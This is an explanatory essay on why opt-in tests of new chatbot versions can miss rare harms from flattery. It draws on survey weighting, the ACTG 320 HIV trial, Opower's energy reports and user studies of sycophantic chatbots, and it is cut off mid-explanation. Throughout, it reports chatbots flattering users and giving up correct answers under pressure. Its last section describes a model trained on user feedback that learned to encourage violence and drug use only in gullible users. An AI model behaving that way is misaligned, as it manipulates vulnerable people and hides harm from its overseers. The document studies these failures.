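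The Xbox poll suggests looking for a trait that is almost the same as the outcome. A person's vote in 2008 is a very good guide to their vote in 2012. The nearest equivalent for flattery may be how a user reacted to an earlier flattering model. For instance, OpenAI could identify users who began talking to ChatGPT for hours a day after its updates in spring 2025, and check whether its testers include a proportionate number of them. Some of those users will have had other reasons for talking more, and this measure would miss anyone who became vulnerable later, but it is probably more informative than age or country.

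The company would also have to measure these traits before the test begins. Wang and colleagues asked about party only once, before a player's first poll, so a player who switched candidates in October kept the same party on record. If a chatbot company sorted testers by how much they used the new model, it could mistake an effect of the model for a trait of the tester.

Regression helps less with vulnerable users than it did with older women. In the Xbox sample, even the group that Gelman and colleagues followed included more than 5,000 women. A cohort of 10,000 might contain only 3 people with heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, so regression would base its estimate for them almost entirely on the pattern among everyone else. The four-cell example also assumed that the effects of age and sex add up. That is often reasonable for voting, but flattery might do little to someone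 who is only lonely or only sleepless and a great deal to someone who is both, and a model that adds up the separate effects would miss this.

### Change and level

In *Big data, big problems*, a response to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that their Delphi-Facebook survey overestimated vaccination, but object that Bradley and colleagues judged it by the wrong standard. They had designed the survey to detect changes over time and differences between places, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and a constant bias doesn't prevent that. They calculate that on 27 March 2021, near the survey's worst point, matching its accuracy would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people for ranking the states by vaccination rate, but only about 20 for estimating the national rate.

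They also argue that the error could have grown without the sample getting worse. In their model, the population has two equal groups. People in the first group are twice as likely to be vaccinated as people in the second, and four times as likely to respond. When 20% of the first group are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey's estimate is 18%. When 80% of the first group are vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error has grown from 3 percentage points to 12, although nobody has become more or less willing to respond.

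Yang and colleagues later confirmed that the survey measured weekly changes in the vaccination rate far better than the rate itself. Between February and May 2021, its median error was 12.8 percentage points for the rate but 0.7 points for the weekly change. The median effective sample size was 15 for the rate and 10,113 for the weekly change.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the true rate rose by only about 3.5 points a week, so an error of 0.7 points is about a fifth of the weekly change. The errors also mostly went in the same direction, and over three months they added up to roughly 10 points. Bradley and colleagues are therefore right that the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccination. Reinhart and Tibshirani are also right that it showed clearly when and how fast vaccination was rising, so someone looking for a sudden jump could have relied on it.

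Reinhart and Tibshirani's other main objection is that Meng's identity assumes true answers. Some unvaccinated people may have told the Facebook survey that they had been vaccinated because they were embarrassed to say otherwise. Axios-Ipsos asked people whether they knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and "Yes, I have" was one of the possible answers. An unvaccinated person could truthfully say yes by choosing a relative or a friend. Nobody tested the two questions on the same people, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the surveys this explains. Testers who are too embarrassed to admit depending on a chatbot would create the same problem, and weighting by age or hours of use wouldn't reveal it.

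### Comparing two versions of a model

A company deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know whether it is worse than the current one, so the change in ratings matters more than their level. If similar people join each cohort and answer in a similar way, much of the bias in their ratings will cancel out when the company compares one cohort with the next. But if the company advertises the new version as warmer, different people may sign up, and the apparent change in the model will partly be a change in the testers. People who dislike the new version may also drop out before the final questionnaire, as some Democrats stopped answering polls after a bad debate in 2012.

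Randomly assigning the members of one cohort to the old or the new version removes this problem if few people drop out, because the volunteers in both groups are then unusual in the same way. If the new version flatters all kinds of people about 10 percentage points more often, even a cohort of young programmers would reveal the increase, as long as they talked about subjects on which flattery occurs.

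The comparison can still give a badly wrong estimate of harm. Meng's identity applies to any average, including the average difference between how a user would fare with the new version and with the old one. The error in that average depends on whether the people who would suffer most are less likely to join. Suppose again that the new version harms 10% of the 0.15% of users with heightened attachment, and nobody else, and that these users volunteer at a fifth of the usual rate. The new version then harms 15 more people per 100,000 among all users, but only 3 more per 100,000 among volunteers. The error is 0.012 percentage points, which would be negligible in a poll, but across 800 million users the estimate would miss 96,000 harmed people.

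## Carrying a measured effect to other people: an HIV trial and an energy programme

Doctors often have to decide whether a treatment that worked in a randomised trial will also work for patients unlike those in the trial. Researchers have developed methods for this that resemble poll weighting, except that they adjust a treatment's effect instead of an average opinion. Cole and Stuart (2010) gave an early and influential demonstration in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, using the HIV drug trial ACTG 320.

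### A trial of HIV drugs

In 1996 the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a US research network, enrolled 1,156 adults with HIV and randomly assigned 577 to a new three-drug combination and 579 to an older two-drug one. It followed them for up to a year. About 6% of people on the new combination developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% on the old one. The hazard ratio was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.77), meaning that at any point in the year, people on the new combination were developing AIDS or dying at about half the rate of the others.

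Cole and Stuart asked what this ratio would have been among the people who caught HIV in the United States in 2006. According to the CDC's estimates, these people were younger on average than the trial's participants, and a larger share were women or Black. Buchanan and colleagues explain in *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* that Cole and Stuart used logistic regression to estimate how likely a person was to be in the trial, given their age, sex and race. They then gave more weight to participants of the kinds that were scarce in the trial.

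After weighting, the hazard ratio was 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00). The new drugs still looked effective, though slightly less so. The interval widened because the weighting gave much more influence to a fairly small number of young participants. Its upper end reached 1, which would mean no benefit.

Weighting by age, sex and race was probably not enough to make the trial's participants represent newly infected people. ACTG 320 accepted only people with a CD4 count of 200 or less, a sign that HIV had already badly damaged their immune systems. Someone who caught the virus a few months ago usually has a much higher count, and giving extra weight to a 25-year-old with advanced disease doesn't make him resemble a 25-year-old without it. The weighted ratio is best read as what the trial would have found with a different mix of ages, sexes and races. Even if the ratio applied to newly infected people,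 the drugs would prevent far fewer cases of AIDS among them in the first year, because few of them would develop AIDS that soon even without the drugs.

### The transport formula

Suppose that researchers divide people into groups by some trait *z*, such as age. They measure the effect of a treatment in each group, τ(*z*), and find out each group's share of the target population, *p*\*(*z*). The effect in the target population is then

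target effect = Σ τ(*z*) × *p*\*(*z*).

This is poststratification, as in the Xbox polls, but applied to effects instead of opinions. In an invented example, a new chatbot version strengthens false beliefs in an extra 1% of people who use it mainly for work and an extra 6% of people who use it mainly to talk about their lives. If 90% of testers use it mainly for work and the rest mainly to talk about their lives, the average effect among testers is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 percentage points. If the split among all users is 60% to 40%, the average effect after release will be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 points, twice the effect among testers.

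A trait that changes the size of an effect is called an effect modifier. Differences between testers and other users cause an error only if they are in effect modifiers. If testers are richer than average but wealth doesn't change how flattery affects people, the company can ignore wealth.

Whether a trait is an effect modifier also depends on how researchers express the effect. A version that doubles everyone's risk might raise it from 1% to 2% in people who sleep well and from 10% to 20% in people who don't. Sleep doesn't modify the ratio, which is 2 for both groups, but it does modify the difference, which is 1 point for good sleepers and 10 for bad ones. A company that wants to know how many people it will harm needs the difference. (Hazard ratios can't simply be averaged with the formula, which is why Cole and Stuart weighted the participants first and then recalculated the ratio.)

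The formula gives the right answer under three conditions, in addition to those that any good trial has to meet:

1. Researchers have measured every effect modifier that is more common in one population than in the other.
2. Every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial. This condition is called positivity.
3. Taking part in the trial did not itself change the effect.

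*Identifying target populations to align with decision-makers’ needs* calls the first two strong assumptions and notes that researchers need data on the effect modifiers from both the trial and the target population.

### Selection diagrams

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed selection diagrams to work out which traits to weight by. Like an ordinary causal diagram, a selection diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. It also has a square pointing at every variable that behaves differently in the two populations for reasons not otherwise in the diagram. Researchers can use the formula if they find a set of traits, measured before treatment, that separates all the squares from the outcome. For instance, if a square points at "lives alone", and living alone makes flattery more harmful, the company can weight by living alone. If a square points directly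 at the harm, testers and other users react differently for some unknown reason, and no weighting will help.

Weighting by everything that differs between the two groups can make the estimate worse. Suppose that testers have the same mix of ages as other users, but the company lends them laptops, so most of them stop using the chatbot on their phones. The testers who still use phones are mostly young. If an analyst gives phone users more weight because there are too few of them, the weighted sample will be too young, although the ages were right to begin with. The estimate will then be wrong if flattery affects young people differently. In the diagram, the square points at the device, which has no effect on harm, so the company should not weight by device.

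Traits that the new version can change, such as hours of use, need more care. To apply the result to other users, the company would need to know how many hours they would spend with the new version, which it can't observe before release.

Researchers draw these diagrams from what they already believe about causes, and leaving out an arrow means assuming that an effect doesn't exist. *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine* used selection diagrams to choose its weighting variables when it applied findings from two trials of opioid addiction treatment to three real-world populations. A diagram makes the assumptions easier for a critic to find, but they may still be wrong, and researchers have much less knowledge to base them on for chatbots than for addiction medicine.

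### Inverse-odds weights for 10,000 testers

With many traits there are too many groups to handle one by one, so researchers usually weight individuals. They combine the trial's participants with a sample from the target population, then use a regression to predict each person's probability *p* of being a participant from their traits. Each participant's weight is (1 − *p*)/*p*, the inverse of the odds of being a participant. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention*, which applied the results of a trial in Zambia and South Africa to other people, multiplied these weights by others that compensated for people who dropped out.

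Suppose a crisis group makes up 0.15% of all users but only 3 of a company's 10,000 testers, and the company can tell who belongs to the group. The company combines the testers with a representative sample of 10,000 users.

| | Crisis group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 3 | 9,997 |
| Sample of users | 15 | 9,985 |
| Odds of being a tester | 3/15 = 0.2 | 9,997/9,985 ≈ 1.001 |
| Weight | 5 | 0.999 |

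These weights give the cohort exactly the right proportion of people in crisis, but the estimate for that group still comes from 3 people.

Suppose that the company randomly assigns 2 of the 3 testers in crisis to the new version and 1 to the old. As in the earlier example, the new version harms 10% of people in crisis and nobody else, which is 15 per 100,000 of all users. There is an 81% chance that neither of the 2 testers is harmed, which makes the company's estimate 0. There is an 18% chance that one is harmed, which makes the estimated effect 50% in the crisis group, or 75 per 100,000 of all users. There is a 1% chance that both are harmed, which makes the estimate 150 per 100,000. These estimates average 15 when weighted by their probabilities, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single test could come near the true figure. If the company instead tosses a coin for each tester, there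 is a one in four chance that all 3 get the same version, leaving nobody in crisis to compare them with.

Lu and Basu (2024) prove a general version of this problem in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*. As the probability of taking part approaches zero for some kind of person in the target population, the variance of even the best standard estimator grows without limit.

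Analysts often cap very large weights to keep a few people from dominating the result. *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* treated any participation probability below 1% as 1%, and the study of stimulant use trimmed its weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Both methods are sensible when the aim is a stable average. But in this cohort, the 3 testers in crisis have the top 0.03% of weights. Trimming at the 99th percentile would reduce their weight from 5 to 0.999, the same as everyone else's, which would remove the correction for the only people the company was trying to correct for.

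If no one in crisis had volunteered, the weight would be 15 divided by 0. The analyst might not notice, because software would give the 10,000 remaining testers a weight of about 1 each and report a precise effect, which would be the effect on people who aren't in crisis. A regression with several traits could also hide the gap, because it can give a prediction for a kind of person who never appeared in the cohort.

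### When a group is missing

Trials often have rules that exclude some people. Buchanan and colleagues cite a finding that 28% to 68% of the women with HIV in a large US cohort would have been ineligible for AIDS Clinical Trials Group trials. A chatbot company might similarly bar people under 18 from testing a model that teenagers will use after release. Recruiting the missing people is the most direct solution where it is safe and legal. Where it isn't, the company can account for their absence in several ways, each of which requires some assumption.

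Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, compared three of them using a trial in which people received a text message offering either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or ordinary walk-in testing. They removed the women from the data. Among the remaining 1,016 men, 53% of those offered home kits took a test within six weeks, against 21% of those offered walk-in testing. They then tried to predict the effect in a simulated clinic where 57% of the patients were women. Because they still had the women's results, they could check their predictions.

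They could narrow the target population to men. This needs no assumption about women, but the clinic still has to offer women something, and the result no longer helps it decide what to offer. Similarly, a chatbot company that reports its results as valid "for users who are not in crisis" is being honest, but it will still release the model to everyone, including people in crisis.

Another option is to drop gender from the analysis and adjust only for age. This assumes that home kits increase testing by the same amount in women and men of the same age. The equivalent assumption for flattery would be that it affects people in crisis the same way it affects everyone else, which a company has good reason to doubt.

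The third option is to keep the trial's results for men and add a model of how women differ, based on other studies or expert opinion. The analyst repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time giving the model different values from a plausible range. In Zivich and colleagues' tests, only this approach answered the original question accurately, and only when the outside model was good. The numbers in their most accurate model came from the women they had set aside. The comparison therefore confirms that the method works with good information, but a company would have to find that information elsewhere.

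Zivich and colleagues argue persuasively that the simpler options are no more cautious. Applying the men's results to the whole clinic is equivalent to adding an outside model that assumes, with complete certainty, that women don't differ from men at all. Using a vague model is more honest. For people in crisis, a company could combine the rate of bad replies in tests on past conversations with clinicians' estimates of how much damage such replies do. Those estimates would be rough, and the resulting range might be very wide.

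Lu and Basu separate the people a study can't tell us about from the people it can. They divide the target population into an unrepresented group, whom the study's rules exclude, an underrepresented group, who had only a tiny chance of being in it, and a well-represented group. The overall effect is

τ = *p*₁τ₁ + *p*₂τ₂ + *p*₃τ₃,

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the three groups' shares of the target population and τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the effects in them. Researchers estimate τ₃ by weighting and try out a range of values for τ₁ and τ₂. In the chatbot example, teenagers would be unrepresented, people in crisis would be underrepresented, and most other adults would be well represented.

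The method still assumes that the researchers have measured the traits that put people in each group. They also have to decide how small a chance of taking part is too small. Lu and Basu suggest setting the cut-off so that a chosen share of the target population counts as well represented. If a company chose 99%, the remaining 1% could easily include all of a crisis group that makes up 0.15% of users.

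Calculating bounds requires the fewest assumptions. A new version can harm at most 100% of people in crisis, who make up 0.15% of users. If the company assumes only that the version doesn't help them, its effect on this group adds between 0 and 150 harmed people per 100,000 users, or between 0 and 1.2 million among 800 million users. The true number certainly falls within this range, but the range is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to release the model.

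Working backwards from the decision may be more useful. Suppose the company would refuse to release a version that harmed more than 10 users in 100,000. Since 150 of every 100,000 users are in crisis, the version would exceed that limit if it harmed more than 10/150, or about 7%, of them. The company can then ask clinicians whether the kind of replies its testers have reported could plausibly harm 7% of people in crisis. This calculation shows how much the decision depends on the missing evidence, though it doesn't supply that evidence.

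A milder gap arises when testers have reported a trait that nobody has measured among all users. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* describes methods for this case, and the simplest uses a linear model. If a new version raises loneliness scores by 1 point in testers who live with others and by 4 points in those who live alone, the average effect is 1 + 3*q*, where *q* is the share of users who live alone. Without knowing *q*, the company can still calculate that the effect is 1.3 points if 10% of users live alone and 2.2 points if 40% do. It has to assume that testers who live alone respond as other people living alone would, and it needs enough of these testers to estimate the 4-point effect reliably, so the method works much better for loneliness than for mania.

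### Testers who know they are testing

Even a cohort with the right mix of people can give the wrong answer if being in a test changes how they behave. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data*, call such influences study engagement effects. These include extra medical care and Hawthorne effects, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. Ung and colleagues consider the absence of these effects a strong and often implausible assumption.

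*Does HAART Efficacy Translate to Effectiveness?* compared patients inside and outside trials at one US clinic, where the same doctors treated both groups. It found some evidence of a "trial effect" on whether treatment suppressed the virus in the early years of combination therapy, when ACTG 320 also took place. A third of the patients had no measurement at six months, and the comparison wasn't randomised, so the difference could partly reflect who joined the trials. If being in a trial did have an effect, weighting ACTG 320 by age, sex and race would not have removed it.

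In *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025) study one way participation can change a result: by changing how many people follow the treatment. Their example is a trial of 570 people with opioid addiction that compared the drugs naltrexone and buprenorphine. Both are hard to start because patients first have to go without opioids, for several days in the case of naltrexone. The trial paid participants for their time and gave them more contact with staff, and 72% of those assigned to naltrexone and 94% of those assigned to buprenorphine started treatment. In another trial, the figures were 47% and 73%.

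Random assignment doesn't solve this problem. By those figures, the other trial's rate was about 65% of the first trial's for naltrexone and 78% for buprenorphine. A trial with this much support therefore helps naltrexone, the harder treatment, more than it helps buprenorphine, and makes naltrexone compare better than it would in an ordinary clinic.

Ross and colleagues correct for this with an extra number, δ, which is the rate of adherence outside the trial divided by the rate inside it among similar people. If a proportion *m* of participants follow the treatment, the expected outcome outside the trial is

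(outcome with adherence) × *m*δ + (outcome without adherence) × (1 − *m*δ).

Setting δ to 1 gives the ordinary transport formula, so anyone who uses that formula assumes that the trial did not affect adherence. δ can't be estimated from the trial's data, so Ross and colleagues recommend trying a range of values based on outside knowledge.

Confiding in a chatbot might be the counterpart of taking the drug. Medical trials usually increase adherence, so Ross and colleagues expect δ to be below 1. A chatbot test could well have the opposite effect if testers keep their private lives out of their conversations. Suppose the old version harms 1% of people who confide in it, the new version harms 2%, and neither harms anyone else. If 10% of testers confide, the test will show a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If 30% of similar people confide when they aren't testing, δ is 3 and the real difference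 is 0.3 points. The test would miss two thirds of the added harm, even if the company assigned the versions at random and recruited testers who were representative of its users.

A chatbot company has an advantage over the addiction researchers because it can compare what testers talked about before and during the test. If the share of personal conversations falls from 30% to 10% in the week testers join, δ is probably close to 3. The company would need to make the same comparison for people who hadn't joined, in case everyone was talking less about their lives that week.

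The correction would still assume that, once the company has adjusted for measured traits, people who confide in a chatbot even while testing it are like those who confide only in private. The first group may be less troubled or less guarded. The method also leaves out any direct effect of the test on the outcome, such as the protection testers may get from a warning about flattery.

### Opower's energy reports

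Researchers who apply a measured effect to another population can rarely check whether it was right, because they seldom repeat the trial there. An American company called Opower repeated its trial many times. It worked with electricity suppliers to post letters to households that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave advice on how to save. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 58 suppliers, covering 8.6 million households.

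Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten trials to predict the average result of the next 101. The conditions for prediction were unusually favourable. He had data on 508,295 households in ten places across the country, including their income, heating, house size and past electricity use. The letters were much the same everywhere. Households generally didn't know they were in a study, and only about 0.6% of those receiving letters opted out in the first year, so volunteering and Hawthorne effects were unlikely to have distorted the results.

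Allcott made the prediction in two ways. One weighted the households in the first ten trials so that their average characteristics matched those at the later sites. The other used a linear model to estimate how much each characteristic changed the savings, then adjusted for the differences in averages. The table shows first-year savings, adjusted for how often each site sent letters.

| | Average saving in electricity |
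|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by weighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the linear model | 1.92% |
| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

Both predictions were too high. Weighting did no better than assuming that the later sites would match the first ten, and the linear model did worse. Homes with electric heating did save about one percentage point more than others, as the model estimated. Such homes were more common at the later sites, which raised the model's prediction, but the actual savings there were lower. Allcott's separate predictions for each later site had no correlation with the results. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

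The households at the later sites were not very different from the earlier ones on the characteristics that mattered most in the data, so an obvious shortage of some kind of household is unlikely to explain the failure. The sites themselves differed in ways that the household data didn't capture. Allcott found three main reasons:

- **Environmental attitudes and income:** Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were keener to try the letters, and their customers responded more.
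- **Ownership:** Suppliers owned by investors mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to anything their supplier sent them.
- **Targeting:** Many suppliers began with customers who used a lot of electricity and had more to save, then extended the programme to others. On average, each new group of customers at the same supplier saved 0.09 percentage points less than the one before.

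Only the targeting was deliberate. Opower's founders started with personal contacts and cold calls, and talked to between 50 and 100 suppliers to get their first ten. According to the company's president, nobody knew much then about where the letters would work best. The suppliers that agreed happened to have customers who were easier to persuade.

Household income and education made no clear difference to savings within the first ten trials, so a standard procedure for choosing variables discarded them. But when Allcott compared suppliers across all 111 trials, richer and more environmentally minded areas saved more. A chatbot company could make the same mistake. If nearly all its testers are comfortable with technology, small differences in that comfort may have no visible connection with harm. The analyst will then leave it out of the weights, even though it could matter a great deal for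 users who are very different from the testers.

Even information about the suppliers explained just under a third of the decline in savings between earlier and later trials. Allcott suspects that unmeasured differences between sites account for much of the rest. Some of the decline may also be unrelated to selection, because households might already have made the easiest savings by the time of the later trials.

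Suppliers chose to join Opower's programme but households didn't, so its experience is not a direct test of volunteer bias. In one respect this makes it more worrying for a chatbot company, whose testers would also be self-selected as individuals. The direction of the error may differ too. The first Opower trials exaggerated a benefit because early suppliers had unusually responsive customers, whereas a chatbot company would understate a harm if its testers were unusually resistant to flattery.

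Random assignment is still worth using despite these problems. Allcott also estimated the savings at the first ten sites without the control groups, by comparing households' electricity use before and after the letters began. This gave 2.92%, compared with 1.67% in the randomised trials. The error of 1.25 percentage points was about twice the largest error from applying the trials' results to other sites. A company that has only volunteers will still learn more by randomly assigning them to two versions than by watching what happens to its users after an update.

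Choosing the sites at random would have given a more accurate estimate of the overall average than any adjustment Allcott tried. Adjusting for suppliers' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 trials, and even with more trials it was less accurate than a random sample of the same number of sites. A chatbot company can't force people to take part in a test, but it can choose at random which countries, languages and types of account to invite, instead of starting with the customers who ask.

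## Experiments in which people prefer the answer that misleads them

Even if a company invites the right testers, it still relies on them to report what went wrong. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may think it gave excellent advice. Since 2025, several research groups have measured both how flattering chatbots affect people and what those people think of the chatbots.

### Advice after a quarrel

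Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was at fault. Members had voted against the poster in every case. Eleven AI models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, still approved of the poster's actions 51% of the time on average. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers did. Newer models may flatter less, but flattery probably affects people much as it did before.

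To measure that effect, the researchers asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. They randomly assigned each participant to a version that took the participant's side or one that disapproved of what the participant had done. The flattering version approved about as often as leading commercial models do.

People who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies 9% better, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, so as testers of a new model they would have recommended releasing it.

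The researchers detected the harm anyway, because they asked participants about the quarrel as well as the chatbot and had a second group for comparison. A company could do both in an opt-in test. Judging by the published confidence interval, a test with about 480 people, half on each version, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size on willingness to repair a relationship. Successive versions of a product would differ much less than these two chatbots. If the effect were a quarter as large, the company would need 16 times as many testers, or roughly 7,700. That is still far fewer than the 575,000 needed to compare rates of a rare crisis.

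Part of the difference may have come from the comparison chatbot's disapproval of what participants had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody independently judged the real quarrels, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Flattery had larger effects here, raising people's sense of being right by 43% to 62% and reducing their willingness to make amends by 21% to 28%.

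Personal traits made little difference to these effects, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, however, flattery swayed people more if they had a positive attitude to AI. Testing with a group of enthusiasts might therefore slightly overstate this mild, common kind of harm, even while it misses most of the severe kind.

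Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They called the chatbot objective about equally often whether or not it flattered them (7% and 8%), according to an appendix to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' October 2025 preprint. A tester's remark that a new model seems objective is therefore almost no evidence about whether it is.

### Three weeks of flattery

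One conversation may be too short for people to tire of flattery or see its effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

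People who used the flattering chatbot consistently felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

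This difference is small, and the researchers had classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. If the difference is real, no tester could have reported it, because it appears only when researchers compare the averages of two groups. A woman whose friends have started to seem slightly less understanding can't tell that her satisfaction score would have been 0.19 points higher with another chatbot, and she has no particular reason to suspect the chatbot.

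In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of a group of testers might therefore prefer a less flattering model, but a company that simply counted votes would still choose the flattering one.

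### Novices who blamed themselves

Bad advice is easier to notice in technical work than in personal matters, which rarely have a right answer. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix four planted mistakes in each of two programs that train prediction models. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a more candid one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes per program.

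With the candid chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of questions based on misconceptions, but the sycophantic one tended to confirm the misconceptions, and students then spent their time on fixes that didn't help.

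Even so, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When asked what differences they had noticed, 12 of the 24 students said none, 5 mentioned only things such as formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and 7 described something like sycophancy.

The students rated their own improvement lower with the sycophantic chatbot, so they did sense that the work had gone worse. But many attributed any difference to how they had used the chatbot. One believed they had done badly because they asked irrelevant questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. A tester who reasons like this sees no fault in the chatbot to report. The company could still discover the problem by checking whether the repaired program works.

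About half the students said the chatbots they used in everyday life were too agreeable, so they knew about sycophancy in general. The crowd workers in Rehani and colleagues' study, who read other people's conversations, clearly distinguished flattering chatbots from challenging ones. Sycophancy may be easier to see in a conversation about someone else's ideas. If so, a company would learn more from having testers review one another's conversations, with permission, than from having them rate their own.

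On a scale from −100 to 100, sycophancy reduced the accuracy of students' beliefs about the program by an estimated 22 points among lighter users of AI and about 4 points among heavier users. Heavier users were no better at noticing the sycophancy, however. These estimates are rough because there were few students. If the pattern holds more widely, bad technical advice would harm enthusiastic testers less than ordinary users, and the testers would be no more likely to report it.

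### Accuracy and approval

A company might hope that testers would at least notice a drastic change in a model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one model by changing its instructions. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The researchers first asked each version factual questions while a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

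| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the most accurate version as the least respectful and least satisfying. Accuracy under pressure was 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one, but their ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly. A company that replaced its ordinary model with the strongly sycophantic one might therefore see no difference in its testers' ratings.

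Each version in this comparison had only about 50 raters, so a small difference could have gone undetected. The participants also discussed opinions, which gave them little chance to catch the chatbot abandoning a correct answer, so they didn't knowingly prefer falsehood. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and disagreement separately, so the objective version may have lost points for its tone rather than for disagreeing.

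In the second experiment, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. The emails improved by about the same amount whichever version people used. Flattery apparently did no harm here, perhaps because writing to a landlord about noisy neighbours is easy without much help.

Most participants in these studies were paid volunteers. Bo and colleagues gave their students a gift card worth 25 Canadian dollars, and Naveed and Fain paid about $20 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Paid participants may resemble ordinary users better than product enthusiasts do, because many come for the money. But they talk to the chatbot because a researcher has asked them to, and few people in a severe crisis are likely to sign up. Cheng and colleagues also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. The experiments are therefore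 good evidence about mild harm to ordinary people, but they provide little evidence about cases like the man with the bus timetable.

### Warning the testers

If testers don't notice flattery, a company could tell them to expect it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people recruited through Prolific at $12 an hour. Each person talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no label or one of three banners above the chat. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

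The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, but these effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The trial can't rule out that the strongest label protects people a little. Its confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 0.20 standard deviations in people's sense of being right, roughly a third of the increase flattery caused in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. The result for repairing the relationship is less certain because flattery had a smaller effect on it.

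A company running an opt-in test has to tell testers what they may be exposed to. Here, knowing about the flattery did little to reduce its effect on people's judgment, although some psychology experiments suggest that people resist an influence once they know about it. The company could therefore probably inform its testers and still measure most of that effect. Testers' opinions of the chatbot would be a less reliable guide to what ordinary users think, because ordinary users get no such warning and would trust it more. Testers who say they distrust the chatbot may also still be influenced by it.

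### Training a model to single people out

In all these experiments, researchers told a chatbot to flatter its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model could learn to treat a small group of users differently without anyone telling it to.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and gave each reply positive or negative feedback. The researchers trained the first model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process several times. In one setting, the simulated users described a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist.

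When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage violence, theft and drug use. The researchers then limited this reward to users whose background text implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were described as independent people who preferred sensible advice. Even when the gullible or dependent users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

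To see why, suppose the rewards are simplified so that a user gives 1 point for a reply they like and 0 for one they don't.

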